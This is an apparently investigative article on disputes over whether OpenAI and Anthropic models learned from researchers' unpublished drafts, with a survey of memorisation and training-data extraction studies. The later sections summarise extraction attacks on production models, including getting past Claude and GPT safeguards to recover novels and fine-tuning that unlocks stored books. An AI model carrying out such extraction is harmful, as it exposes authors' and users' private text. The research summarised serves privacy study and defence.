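On the evening of Wednesday 9 September, OpenAI gave The New York Times a much firmer answer, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The company said "categorically" that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months could have affected the model, through training or otherwise. It gave the same answer to Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, which published it on 11 September. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked why the answer covered only two months and how OpenAI could now be certain of something it had been unable to rule out before.

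The two statements can both be true. Tuesday's covered de-identified data from both men's use of any OpenAI product over any period, while Wednesday's covered one man's prompts in one product since about 9 July. On Wednesday OpenAI ruled out part of what it could not rule out the day before, and it did not withdraw its earlier statement about the rest.

OpenAI has not explained what it checked in between. It may have looked up the dates of its training data. Preparing chats for training takes time, so the newest Codex material in the model's datasets may have been more than two months old. Any later prompts could not have affected the model, whatever the user's settings, which would explain both the certainty and the odd period. But the cutoff would have to apply to every stage of training, because OpenAI was still training the model in September and gave the agents a newer version partway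 through the effort.

The company might instead have looked at Buckmaster's account and found that he had opted out. An opt-out would normally cover the whole year, so it explains the two-month period only if he changed his settings or plan in July. Or OpenAI's press office may simply have chosen the period in which the pair made their breakthrough, because reporters were asking about it.

Those two months include the Euler proof of 15 August and its verification, but not the roughly ten months in which the pair worked through the literature and improved earlier results. Unfinished work can still help a competitor, since it shows which approaches fail and which one two experts have decided to pursue. The denial also does not cover anything typed into ChatGPT or anything Alpöge typed. What Alpöge typed could matter because Buckmaster recalls that Alpöge sent him the first version of the proof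 that a model had generated.

### Why removing names does not remove an idea

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote on X that OpenAI does use feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex "in a holistic way", and that every company with a language model does the same. Some readers concluded that opting out makes no difference, though Chen did not say so. By "holistic" he presumably meant that OpenAI trains on many conversations to improve its models in general, without looking for any one user's discoveries.

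De-identification, however, would protect a mathematician's idea no better than the postdoc's table of alloy measurements. Suppose a mathematician proposes in a draft that the speed of the nth layer of fluid should shrink like e^(−eⁿ), while its ripples narrow so quickly that the swirl still becomes steeper from layer to layer. Laín-Sanclemente gives a choice of this kind in the seminar notes, to make an awkward term small enough for the force to absorb. Software that looks for names, addresses and account numbers would find nothing to delete, and a specialist could use the idea immediately.

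Because the names were removed, OpenAI also cannot find Buckmaster's drafts in its training data by searching for his name. That may be why the company could say confidently that nobody had opened his files but could not rule out that his words were in the training data.

### How similar the proofs are

In the Euler case, the two groups proved different results. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge used a smooth force, and their flow is symmetric about an axis. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* uses no force. A proof without a force is harder because, in the cascade method, the force introduces each new layer and absorbs the errors. Without it, the initial flow has to set up everything that happens later. Someone who had copied Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof would still have had to do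 most of the work of removing the force.

The Navier–Stokes proof is a better test because it is the result Buckmaster suspected OpenAI of reaching by his route. OpenAI's flow is a single vortex that collapses towards a point. If τ is the time left before blowup, the radius of the vortex shrinks roughly like √τ. Its height shrinks slightly more slowly, so the vortex becomes long and thin. The speed grows slightly faster than 1/√τ, but the volume shrinks so quickly that the energy of the vortex tends to zero.

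The equations balance inside this core and in the calmer flow far outside it, but not in the ring between, where the force needed to balance them would become infinite. OpenAI therefore fills the ring with small waves, which it calls pulses. The vortex makes the pulses grow, and on average they carry just enough momentum to correct the imbalance. Viscosity then damps them. Further corrections remove the remaining errors until only a smooth force is left.

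In the Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa method, by contrast, each layer makes the next one grow, and no single vortex drives the blowup. Laín-Sanclemente treats self-similar solutions, which keep their shape as they shrink, and layer cascades as the two main ways to control a blowup. The core of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes flow is self-similar, but the seminar notes list OpenAI beside Alpöge and Buckmaster among those who have used cascades. The cascade description fits OpenAI's Euler proof best, since that proof repeats one construction at ever finer scales. If Laín-Sanclemente had that proof in mind, a specialist has grouped it with Alpöge and Buckmaster's work, although Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI had solved Euler by totally different means.

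Scientific American wrote on 8 September that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, and Quanta Magazine wrote that both groups had relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. At the time, specialists had had hardly any time to read the proof, which is more than 160 pages long.

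Later work supports Altman on the mechanism. In November, Lei and Ren simplified the Navier–Stokes proof in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). They describe the same combination of a collapsing vortex and oscillating pulses, and they credit OpenAI with two ideas that make it work. Buckmaster's group and OpenAI certainly both chose to look for a blowup with a smooth force, which probably explains the early reports that their methods were similar.

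OpenAI's summary of earlier work does not mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. It cites a well-known paper by Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol on convex integration, a technique that builds solutions out of rapid oscillations, and credits related work for the idea of using oscillations to supply a missing stress. Buckmaster and his co-authors say that convex integration inspired some of their ideas for the porous-medium proof. He had published on the technique years before, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the web, so any influence he had on OpenAI's work could have come from his published research.

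### Four explanations

The pair proved their Euler result 13 days before OpenAI began training its model. For drafts in their chats to have helped train it, OpenAI would have had to put them into a dataset within two weeks or add them during training. OpenAI has called this impossible, which is the sort of claim a company can check from its own records.

Drafts from the previous autumn or spring could have reached a training dataset in time. But the method the drafts started from was already public, so the model could have learned it from published papers. To learn from the drafts, the model would also have had to retain something specific from a few documents among trillions of words, which memorisation experiments suggest is rare. The differences between the proofs make it unlikely that a model reproduced the pair's argument. They do not rule out a weaker influence, such as a tendency to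 try smooth forcing first, which would leave no trace in the finished proof.

Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, told Axios that AI companies read users' chats and copy their ideas every day. He gave no evidence about this case, and OpenAI's behaviour, as the company describes it, is hard to reconcile with his accusation. Anyone who had read the drafts would have known that the pair had solved forced Euler and not Navier–Stokes. Yet OpenAI says it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes until the calls of 6 September, and it offered to publish jointly and recognise their priority. It also set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, which would have been a strange use of a stolen plan.

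OpenAI admits that a rumour started the effort, and Altman wrote that the company was curious whether its own models could do the same. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) suggested on 8 September that a rumour may now be enough to set off a race. He compared mathematics with computer security. Anil Madhavapeddy had recently pointed out that when people in that field hear a program has an unpatched flaw, they can send their own agents to find it.

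A company with a powerful model has hundreds of unsolved problems to choose from, and it cannot tell whether a given problem will take another week or another century to solve. News that someone has solved a problem with a language model removes much of that doubt, and it can justify spending millions of dollars on a search that would otherwise have looked reckless. Even false news can have this effect. OpenAI's mistaken belief that somebody had solved Navier–Stokes was enough to prompt its search.

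A rumour can also reveal more than the existence of a solution. Buckmaster considers forcing such an unusual choice that OpenAI's use of the word was a "bright red flag" to him, and he doubts that a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI says it gave all four official versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, and two of those versions permit a force. An agent asked to show a breakdown would have good reason to use a force, because it makes the task easier. Still, if the rumour included the word "forced", or even just Buckmaster's name, it would have narrowed the search considerably.

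His own email may have narrowed it further. He did not mention fluids, but that is his field, and after 3 September at least one mathematician at OpenAI knew that he had results ready to post. If the Euler agents started with the others on 1 September, their 50 hours ended around 3 September, just as OpenAI was deciding to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it made that decision because of the Euler result, and says only that it realised "later" whom the rumour concerned. Dated internal messages would show whether the decision or the realisation came first.

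The scale of the search makes it plausible that the agents found the result independently. While solving Navier–Stokes, they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, and OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The problem also seems to have been ready to be solved. Terence Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, on the blog What's new, that experts now widely expected that a smooth force could produce a blowup. *Finite-time blowup*, on the blog Quomodocumque, reports Tao's view that the pair's method was in principle not far from Navier–Stokes itself. But both posts followed the 7 September announcement, so they show how the problem looked to people who already knew about the Euler result.

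OpenAI's staff also guided the agents by choosing the problems, moving agents between them and passing ideas from group to group. The agents' discovery could be independent of Buckmaster's drafts and still depend on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, the staff's guidance and the rumour.

The rumour and the agents' search together explain nearly everything on the public record, including why the effort began on 1 September, why OpenAI misunderstood what the pair had proved and why its vortex is so unlike their layers. Training on older drafts remains possible, but the result can be explained without it. The rumour is the more worrying explanation for other researchers, because opting out keeps a draft out of the provider's training but no privacy setting can stop colleagues from talking about it.

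### Records that could settle it

| Question | Record | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Could OpenAI train on these chats? | Each man's plan, and the dates on which he changed his training settings | OpenAI; the two men have part of it |
| Did anyone open them? | The log of staff access to both accounts | OpenAI |
| Did the drafts enter training? | A search of the training data for sentences and formulas from the drafts | OpenAI, using the pair's dated copies |
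| Who first suggested forcing, and when? | Dated prompts and the messages between agents | OpenAI |
| What did the rumour say? | Staff messages from 1 September onwards | OpenAI |

The search of the training data would be the most useful of these. Although de-identification prevents OpenAI from looking up a user, the company could still search for formulas and phrases from the drafts, because a long mathematical draft contains many phrases that occur nowhere else. A search could miss material that a model had summarised or rewritten before training. Finding the drafts would answer Buckmaster's question about training, but it would not show that they had made a difference. To show that, OpenAI would have to train large models with and without the drafts and run each of them on Navier–Stokes many times. Someone writing online as a member of the OpenAI team called such an experiment infeasible,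 and compared the demand for it with asking the company to prove that the phase of the moon had played no part.

The prompts would be much easier to examine. An outside mathematician could read the dated prompts in a few days and establish when the word "forced" first appeared. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge every prompt it had used, and later the proof. Buckmaster writes that he saw one prompt on 6 September, then learned that the staff had produced it with the help of Codex, and that he had not seen the proof when he made his statement.

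Neither an independent audit nor a fuller explanation of the two months appears to have been published by early December 2026. Meanwhile, Lei and Ren note that by 27 November Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a blowup for Navier–Stokes from smooth initial data with no force.

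## The enzyme dispute between Mario Rodríguez Mestre and Anthropic

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. His team had been studying the same enzymes for four years without publishing anything about them, and had discussed them with Claude. Like Buckmaster, he says he cannot tell whether the provider learned from his work.

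### What the agents found

A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the opposite of what cells usually do. Many bacteria have them, and biologists have shown that some of these protect their hosts against phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Anthropic's system consists of a reverse transcriptase found in phages, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long and does not code for a protein. Anthropic calls the system ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

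The repeats resemble a CRISPR array, part of a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the cell copies the short pieces of DNA between the repeats into guide molecules, which lead a cutting enzyme to matching DNA. Nobody has shown that ART does anything similar. When Anthropic's scientists infected bacteria with a Staphylococcus phage, the infected cells made distinct short RNA copies of the array, so the repeats probably have a function. The scientists do not know what it is, and they have not shown that the reverse transcriptase is active.

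Anthropic had asked about 950 agents to look for new and interesting reverse transcriptases in a large DNA database. In 21 hours the agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read. One agent called the DNA beside the ART gene "spectacular" because it could see the repeats "by eye".

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out, the technical report published with the announcement gives more detail. The search ran without human intervention, but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though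 not entirely, by Claude". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

### What Mestre's team shared with Claude

Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". His objection became public in a New York Times article, also published in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), where he said his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* that the team had also been using Anthropic's models regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with them.

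Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, according to Recul, which cites a CNN report. He later discussed Claude's access to his work in an Anadolu Ajansı interview of 16 October, *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*. He said extensions let Claude reach parts of his research environment, including the team's Slack messages and the Google Drive that held its projects. Colleagues who wrote those messages may never have used Claude.

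A private account suggests a personal plan, though neither Mestre nor Anthropic seems to have said which plan he used. His colleagues may have used other accounts. He does not appear to have said whether he had allowed training on his chats, or when he first discussed the repeats with Claude.

Rodríguez Mestre told The New York Times he was concerned that his team's information "was used to train future versions of the models". He does not claim that Anthropic took the work deliberately, and he says he cannot show that it influenced the result. In October he put more weight on a second complaint, that the phrase "autonomous discovery" hides how much people contributed. He argued that the prompt set a narrow biological problem and that experts had prepared the dataset in advance. He told Anadolu Ajansı that he would call the work AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached the result without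 any help from his research.

### Whether Anthropic's denial fits its terms

Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them. It added that it knew of no published work describing the ART system. It did not answer CNN's later request for comment.

Anthropic's denial would have added little to a business contract, which already excludes training by default. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, a business customer controls the personal data its users enter, and Anthropic processes it on the customer's behalf. On a personal account, Anthropic itself controls the data, and its terms let it train on the chats of users who have agreed. Anthropic therefore promised more in its denial than in the terms that probably applied to Mestre.

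Mestre's and Anthropic's claims are easy to reconcile for the first two of his three years with Claude. Willison (2024) quotes a June 2024 statement in which Anthropic said it had never trained a generative model on customer or user data. The claims are harder to reconcile after August 2025, when new consumer terms required every personal user to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Mestre must have made that choice if he kept using a personal account. If he agreed, Anthropic was free to train on his later chats, including any passages he pasted in from the team's Google Drive.

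A company can have permission to train on chats without having done so, and it might well collect them for months before using any. Read literally, Anthropic's sentence means that no version of Claude had learned from a user's chats more than a year after the company began asking for permission. That would be surprising, since Anthropic has confirmed that reviewers read chats from users who allow training. The sentence is easier to believe if "Claude" meant only the model that ran the search. Anthropic could remove the doubt by saying which models it meant and whether "transcripts" includes the de-identified copies it keeps for training.

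Staff access to chats also matters because Anthropic describes building a single team to work on everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. If people on that team could have read users' chats, they could have chosen useful ones for training or taken an idea from them. Anthropic replied that its molecular biologists could do neither, but outsiders cannot inspect the controls that would prevent it.

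### Who was first

Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies identified the reverse transcriptase, but says Claude appears to have been the first to notice the array and the partner protein. Mestre told CNN that the two groups made "essentially the same finding", and he told Anadolu Ajansı that both describe the same genes in the same viruses, which is a closer match than two similar protein families.

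Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, gave him some support, telling The New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." It's unclear whether Shipman meant the enzymes or the whole arrangement, including the repeats. Amodei also acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways.

Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first. By that rule Anthropic has priority, because it released its technical report in September and posted a pre-print on 11 October, while Mestre's team had published nothing. Dated files could still show that his team knew about the repeats earlier. His chats with Claude may be some of his best evidence, if he hasn't deleted them.

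Other biologists were more interested in how little anyone knows about ART. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, reviewed the pre-print and called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results are preliminary and neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain the mechanism. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agents' use of their own judgement was a real change, but said most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. If so, Mestre's team, which has worked on these enzymes since 2022, may still be ahead on the harder part even though it did not announce first.

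### Public DNA, independent discovery or the drafts

Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that most of the genomic data behind his work came from public databases. Anthropic's agents searched a collection covering 1.9 billion protein clusters, presumably built largely from the same public sequences. Two groups that read the same stretch of phage DNA will describe the same genes in the same order. The match that alarmed Mestre would therefore be expected whether the agents had worked independently or learned from him.

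The array also seems easy enough to find without help. A 200-letter unit repeated many times stands out to anyone who looks at the DNA next to the gene, and the agents' task was to look for such oddities. Mestre's team had noticed the repeats without Anthropic, and if Shipman meant the whole arrangement, others had too. The more people who found the array on their own, the less reason there is to suspect a leak. This also makes the discovery less impressive than Anthropic's announcement suggests.

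Published research is enough to explain why Anthropic searched for reverse transcriptases at all. Biologists had spent years cataloguing those that defend bacteria against phages, often by looking for unfamiliar genes next to known ones, and a team of senior molecular biologists would not have needed anyone's drafts to think of looking for more.

If the drafts had any influence, it probably came when the agents cut 3,500 candidates to 20. A model trained on Mestre's chats might have rated a row of repeats beside a reverse transcriptase as slightly more interesting than it otherwise would have, and this would leave no trace in the published result.

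A stronger influence from Mestre's drafts might leave a trace in the agents' reports, such as a laboratory result or his team's nickname for the enzymes, which could not have come from the DNA. A shared mistake would be especially strong evidence, because two groups rarely make the same odd error by chance. Mestre could search Anthropic's publications for overlaps with his drafts, though the agents' full working records would be a much better place to look. So far nobody has reported finding one. Independent discovery from sequence data is the most likely explanation, and if Anthropic's denial is accurate, the drafts did not influence the agents through training.

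### How the evidence differs from the Navier–Stokes case

OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data had contributed, and its firmer denial covered two months of one man's Codex prompts. Anthropic's denial has no time limit and applies to every user. It is also easier to disprove, because it would be false if the training data of the model that ran the search included even one user's chat. But an outsider would need a leak, an audit or a court order to find such a chat.

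Comparing the results is less useful here than it was for Navier–Stokes. Mathematicians can reach a blowup in several ways, so the large difference between OpenAI's collapsing vortex and Buckmaster and Alpöge's layers was informative. Biologists describing the same gene would report the same sequence and neighbouring genes even if they worked independently, because evolution has already fixed both.

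Anthropic could repeat its search with far less computation than OpenAI would need to repeat its work on Navier–Stokes. Anthropic's 949 agent sessions used 215.6 million tokens, whereas OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion, roughly 600 times as many. Anthropic could give the same prompt and database to an older Claude model whose training ended before Mestre's team noticed the repeats. If that model found ART in several runs, that would show the drafts were not necessary for finding it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model would also be less capable at biology.

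## Experiments on whether a model repeats what it was trained on

For a researcher's unpublished text to appear in a stranger's chat, the provider has to select it for training, the model has to memorise it, and the stranger has to get the model to reproduce it. A model memorises training text when it stores specific passages in a way that lets it reproduce them. Computer scientists call the last step extraction.

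Nobody outside the companies can measure how likely they are to select an uploaded draft for training, so experimenters put text into the training data themselves. Their results therefore apply to a draft that a company has already selected, and the risk is lower for one that has only been uploaded.

### Planted secrets

The standard measure of memorisation comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. They write a made-up secret into the training data, train the model, and check whether it now rates that secret as more likely than others of the same form. They call the planted text a canary. Unlike the canary tokens that Dragos put into prompts, it does not alert anyone, so the experimenters have to go looking for it. They score the result as exposure:

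exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

To find the rank, they order the possible secrets from most to least likely according to the model. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. If the true number ranks first, log₂ of its rank is 0 and the exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. A thief with access to the model would guess it on the first attempt, instead of after half a billion attempts on average. A number ranked thousandth has an exposure of about 20. A number in the middle of the list, where it would typically fall if the model had learned nothing, has an exposure of 1.

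In one experiment, the group planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in five megabytes of financial news. The trained model gave that number the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. The model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to memorize the news articles, but it had memorized the number.

A secret can be the most likely candidate under a model and still not appear in its answers. The most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, but the planted number began with 2, so a casual user would have seen a different number. Someone who already knew the first few digits could have obtained the rest.

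The same group also tested Smart Compose, which Google trained on the emails of millions of users to suggest how to finish a sentence in an email. The researchers inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times among about a billion sequences of words. Canaries inserted once left no measurable trace. After 10,000 insertions, exposure reached 10, meaning the canary was about a thousand times likelier than a random alternative but still far too unlikely to extract. By contrast, a translation model with only 100,000 training sentences had fully memorised a canary after four insertions.

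### Extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Researchers next looked for text that nobody had planted. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes generating 200,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and examining those that were most predictable to the model. These samples included the complete text of a common software licence and the email addresses of well-known people. Nearly all of these early finds had probably appeared in the training data many times. The researchers eventually identified by hand about 600 memorised examples from the 40 gigabytes of training text.

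Checking by hand misses much of what a model has memorised. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, instead used open models whose training data anyone can download. They gave a model the beginning of a training passage and counted the passage as extractable if the model exactly produced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words). By this test, a model with six billion parameters had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

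They then chose a sample with many repeated passages to see what drives memorisation. Models ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. Models were more likely to reproduce passages that occurred more often in the training data, and rarely reproduced those repeated only a few times. The largest model completed 33% of passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. To benefit from the longer prompt, a stranger would already need a few hundred words of the draft.

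Some of these matches would have happened without memorisation, because any good model can continue a list of consecutive numbers. To control for this, the group gave the same openings to a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on different data. That model completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for the model trained on the text.

In ordinary use, ChatGPT seemed to reveal almost none of its training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a weakness that made it produce such text 150 times more often, and recovered over 10,000 examples for $200. They identified training text by comparing ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of public web data, so they could not have identified text from a private draft with no public copy.

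### How much a model can hold

A language model is much smaller than the text it learns from, so it cannot store all of it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training models on random sequences. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by storing them. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and more data did not raise this total. With real text, once this capacity was full, models stored less about individual passages and learned more general patterns.

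Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token of training text. If the model spread its capacity evenly, it could store about 19 bits of a 10,000-token manuscript, less than it takes to store one nine-digit number. The real figure may be even lower, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels.

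Experiments with books have shown that models repeat some training texts more fully than others. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover novels from four commercial models. They obtained 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get round the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, and newer models have since replaced all four.

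*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can store text that it never outputs in normal use. When given plot summaries from 81 books, GPT-4o produced no matching passage longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on other novels, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, so the books must have been in the models already.

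Models seem able to memorize passages from famous novels even when those passages are not widely quoted. Liu and colleagues searched two huge collections of web pages and found no match for 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words. The models had probably learned these from complete copies of the books. Famous novels may still be a poor guide to obscure preprints and unpublished manuscripts, because so many copies of the novels exist. Of the 81 books, 80 were in large pirated collections, while an unpublished manuscript has no such copies in circulation.

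### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a particular text, such as a researcher's draft, even if the model does not repeat it. The test relies on the fact that text a model was trained on is usually slightly more predictable to it than comparable text it has not seen.

The strongest version of this test takes a great deal of computing, because experimenters must train many similar models, some with the text and some without, and see which group the model under test resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models to try this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They scored the test by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect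 test scores 1. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. In one model, training on each text twice instead of once raised it from 0.620 to 0.744.

The group then took the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be training data, of which 713 actually were. Extracting even the easiest of the 713 with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts, so none was practical to extract. Proving that a model was trained on a manuscript would therefore not show that it could repeat the manuscript.

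Morris and colleagues found that simpler tests do no better than chance on an average text once a model has trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. Their example, a model with 8 billion parameters, had trained on nearly 1,900 per parameter. The strong test is also hard for an outsider to run on a commercial model, because it requires training similar models on similar data and the provider keeps both the data and the design secret. Buckmaster and Mestre therefore could not have settled their disputes with these tests.

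### Training on chats

The closest experiment to editing a draft in a chatbot comes from OpenAI researchers. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open-weight models on invented exchanges in which a user submits a rough email and the assistant returns a polished one. The polished version of each planted email included a random four-digit code. In some training runs the user's email also contained the code, while in others the researchers blanked it out there, so it appeared only in the answer.

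After training, they hid the code and tested whether the model could recall it. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so the maximum exposure is 13.3. When the code was visible in the user's email, exposure stayed at chance level even after 64 repetitions. When it appeared only in the answer, exposure typically reached the maximum after 16 repetitions, and the model often produced the code outright. A larger model with 20 billion parameters, fine-tuned on bank customers' questions, gave similar results.

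The difference arises because this kind of fine-tuning adjusts the model according to how well it predicts the assistant's answer, and treats the user's message as given. If the message contains the code, the model only has to learn to copy it, but otherwise it must store the code to predict the answer. A scientist who pastes in a paragraph and asks for better English is mostly in the safer position, because the answer largely repeats what is in the message.

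Connected files could be riskier. Anthropic leaves them out of training, but if it trained on an answer that quoted one, the training data would include the quoted passage without the file, much as in the runs with blanked-out codes. Nobody seems to have tested this case, and filters could remove such quotations.

Having text visible in the input also gives only partial protection against memorisation. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that, during fine-tuning, models can memorise personal details that appear only in the input. If a provider uses chats in pretraining, the model learns to predict the user's words as well as the answer, so it cannot rely on copying those words from the input.

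Other experiments with conversations had similar results but used artificial data. In *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 1,000 benchmark dialogues often reproduced customers' preferences, such as price range and food. The test gave the model a list of options, so it shows that the model had learned the preferences, but not that a stranger could get them by chatting. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that training on dialogue and summarisation increased memorisation more than training on question answering or on judging the mood of a text.

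No provider appears to have published an experiment in which it trained a chatbot on real users' chats and then tried to recover those chats. The nearest example is Smart Compose, from 2018.

### One manuscript or fifty drafts

A stranger is very unlikely to obtain a manuscript that appears once in a large training set. Canaries (test sequences planted in the training data) could not be recovered when they appeared once among a billion sequences of email, and models seldom reproduced passages that Carlini, Lee and colleagues found only a few times in the training data.

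Providers can remove identical passages before pretraining, but software that deletes only exact copies would keep most of fifty successive drafts of a paper, because no two drafts are identical. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites evidence that models can assemble information from partly overlapping fragments. The introduction may change in every version while the table of results, the most valuable part, is repeated unchanged.

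The effect of fifty copies depends on the size of the dataset. Even 10,000 copies among a billion sequences were not enough to extract a phrase from Smart Compose. The OpenAI group's fine-tuning runs on bank questions used only about 10,000 examples, and 16 copies were enough when the code was missing from the user's message. A provider that selected a small set of expert conversations for post-training could therefore create more risk than one that mixed the same drafts into trillions of words.

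No fixed number of copies is safe. In the email experiment, moving eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last raised a code's typical exposure from 3.3 to 6.8. With the 20-billion-parameter model, the typical exposure of codes that appeared four times rose from 3.4 to the maximum when the experimenters added other codes that appeared more often. Users can't control when their text appears in training or whether other text is repeated more often, but they can reduce the number of copies. Sending only the paragraph that needs work keeps the results table out of most of them.

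Researchers could plant a random sentence in a draft and later ask a new model to complete it. A correct completion would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the draft. Failure to complete it would mean little, because one planted sentence in a large dataset usually has no detectable effect on the model, and a chatbot does not normally show how it ranked the possible completions.

A stranger also has to recognise when a chatbot's output comes from unpublished research. If a chatbot gives the melting point of an unpublished alloy, the number may be a real measurement or a plausible invention, and nobody can tell which without the draft.

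### Ideas without matching words

Nearly all these tests look for repeated wording, but a model can learn a proof strategy without storing any sentence that describes it. A mathematician may care more about a chatbot suggesting the strategy in an unpublished draft than about a stranger reading the draft's wording.

*Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* describes a model that was given only the opening of a patient's message, which said the patient felt unwell and was 20 years old. The model supplied the height and weight from the rest of the message in slightly different words, which a search for exact matches would miss. Lee, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, found that GPT-2 copied wording, paraphrased text and reused ideas from its training data. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of invented facts, shows that models very often learn a fact without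 being able to reproduce any document that contains it.

In *Hubble* (2025), by contrast, models memorised chat histories that the researchers had planted in the training data but could not work out the personality of the user behind them. Whether a model can reproduce the words is therefore weak evidence of whether it learned the content.

Filters that block exact copying may not stop a model from repeating ideas either. In one test in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a method for suppressing exact reproduction raised the share of outputs that were similar in meaning but not identical from 31% to 36%. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) makes the same point about near copies. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, exact or near-exact matching undercounted the post-training examples that the models reproduced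 by at least a factor of ten compared with counting by meaning.

A model's limited capacity protects an idea less than it protects a table of data. If that capacity is spread evenly over the training data, a manuscript gets about 19 bits, which is too little to store a page of measurements but enough to single out one option among half a million. If the model can already do the mathematics and is missing only which of a few dozen approaches works, five or six bits are enough. It is far from certain that training would use those bits for the right sentence, but the model's size does not rule it out.

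Models do reuse ideas from published papers. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by a language model. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased or borrowed significantly from existing work, and the original researchers confirmed these cases. The documents did not credit the earlier papers, and plagiarism detectors missed the copying. But published papers reach a model through many copies, citations and summaries, which a private chat lacks.

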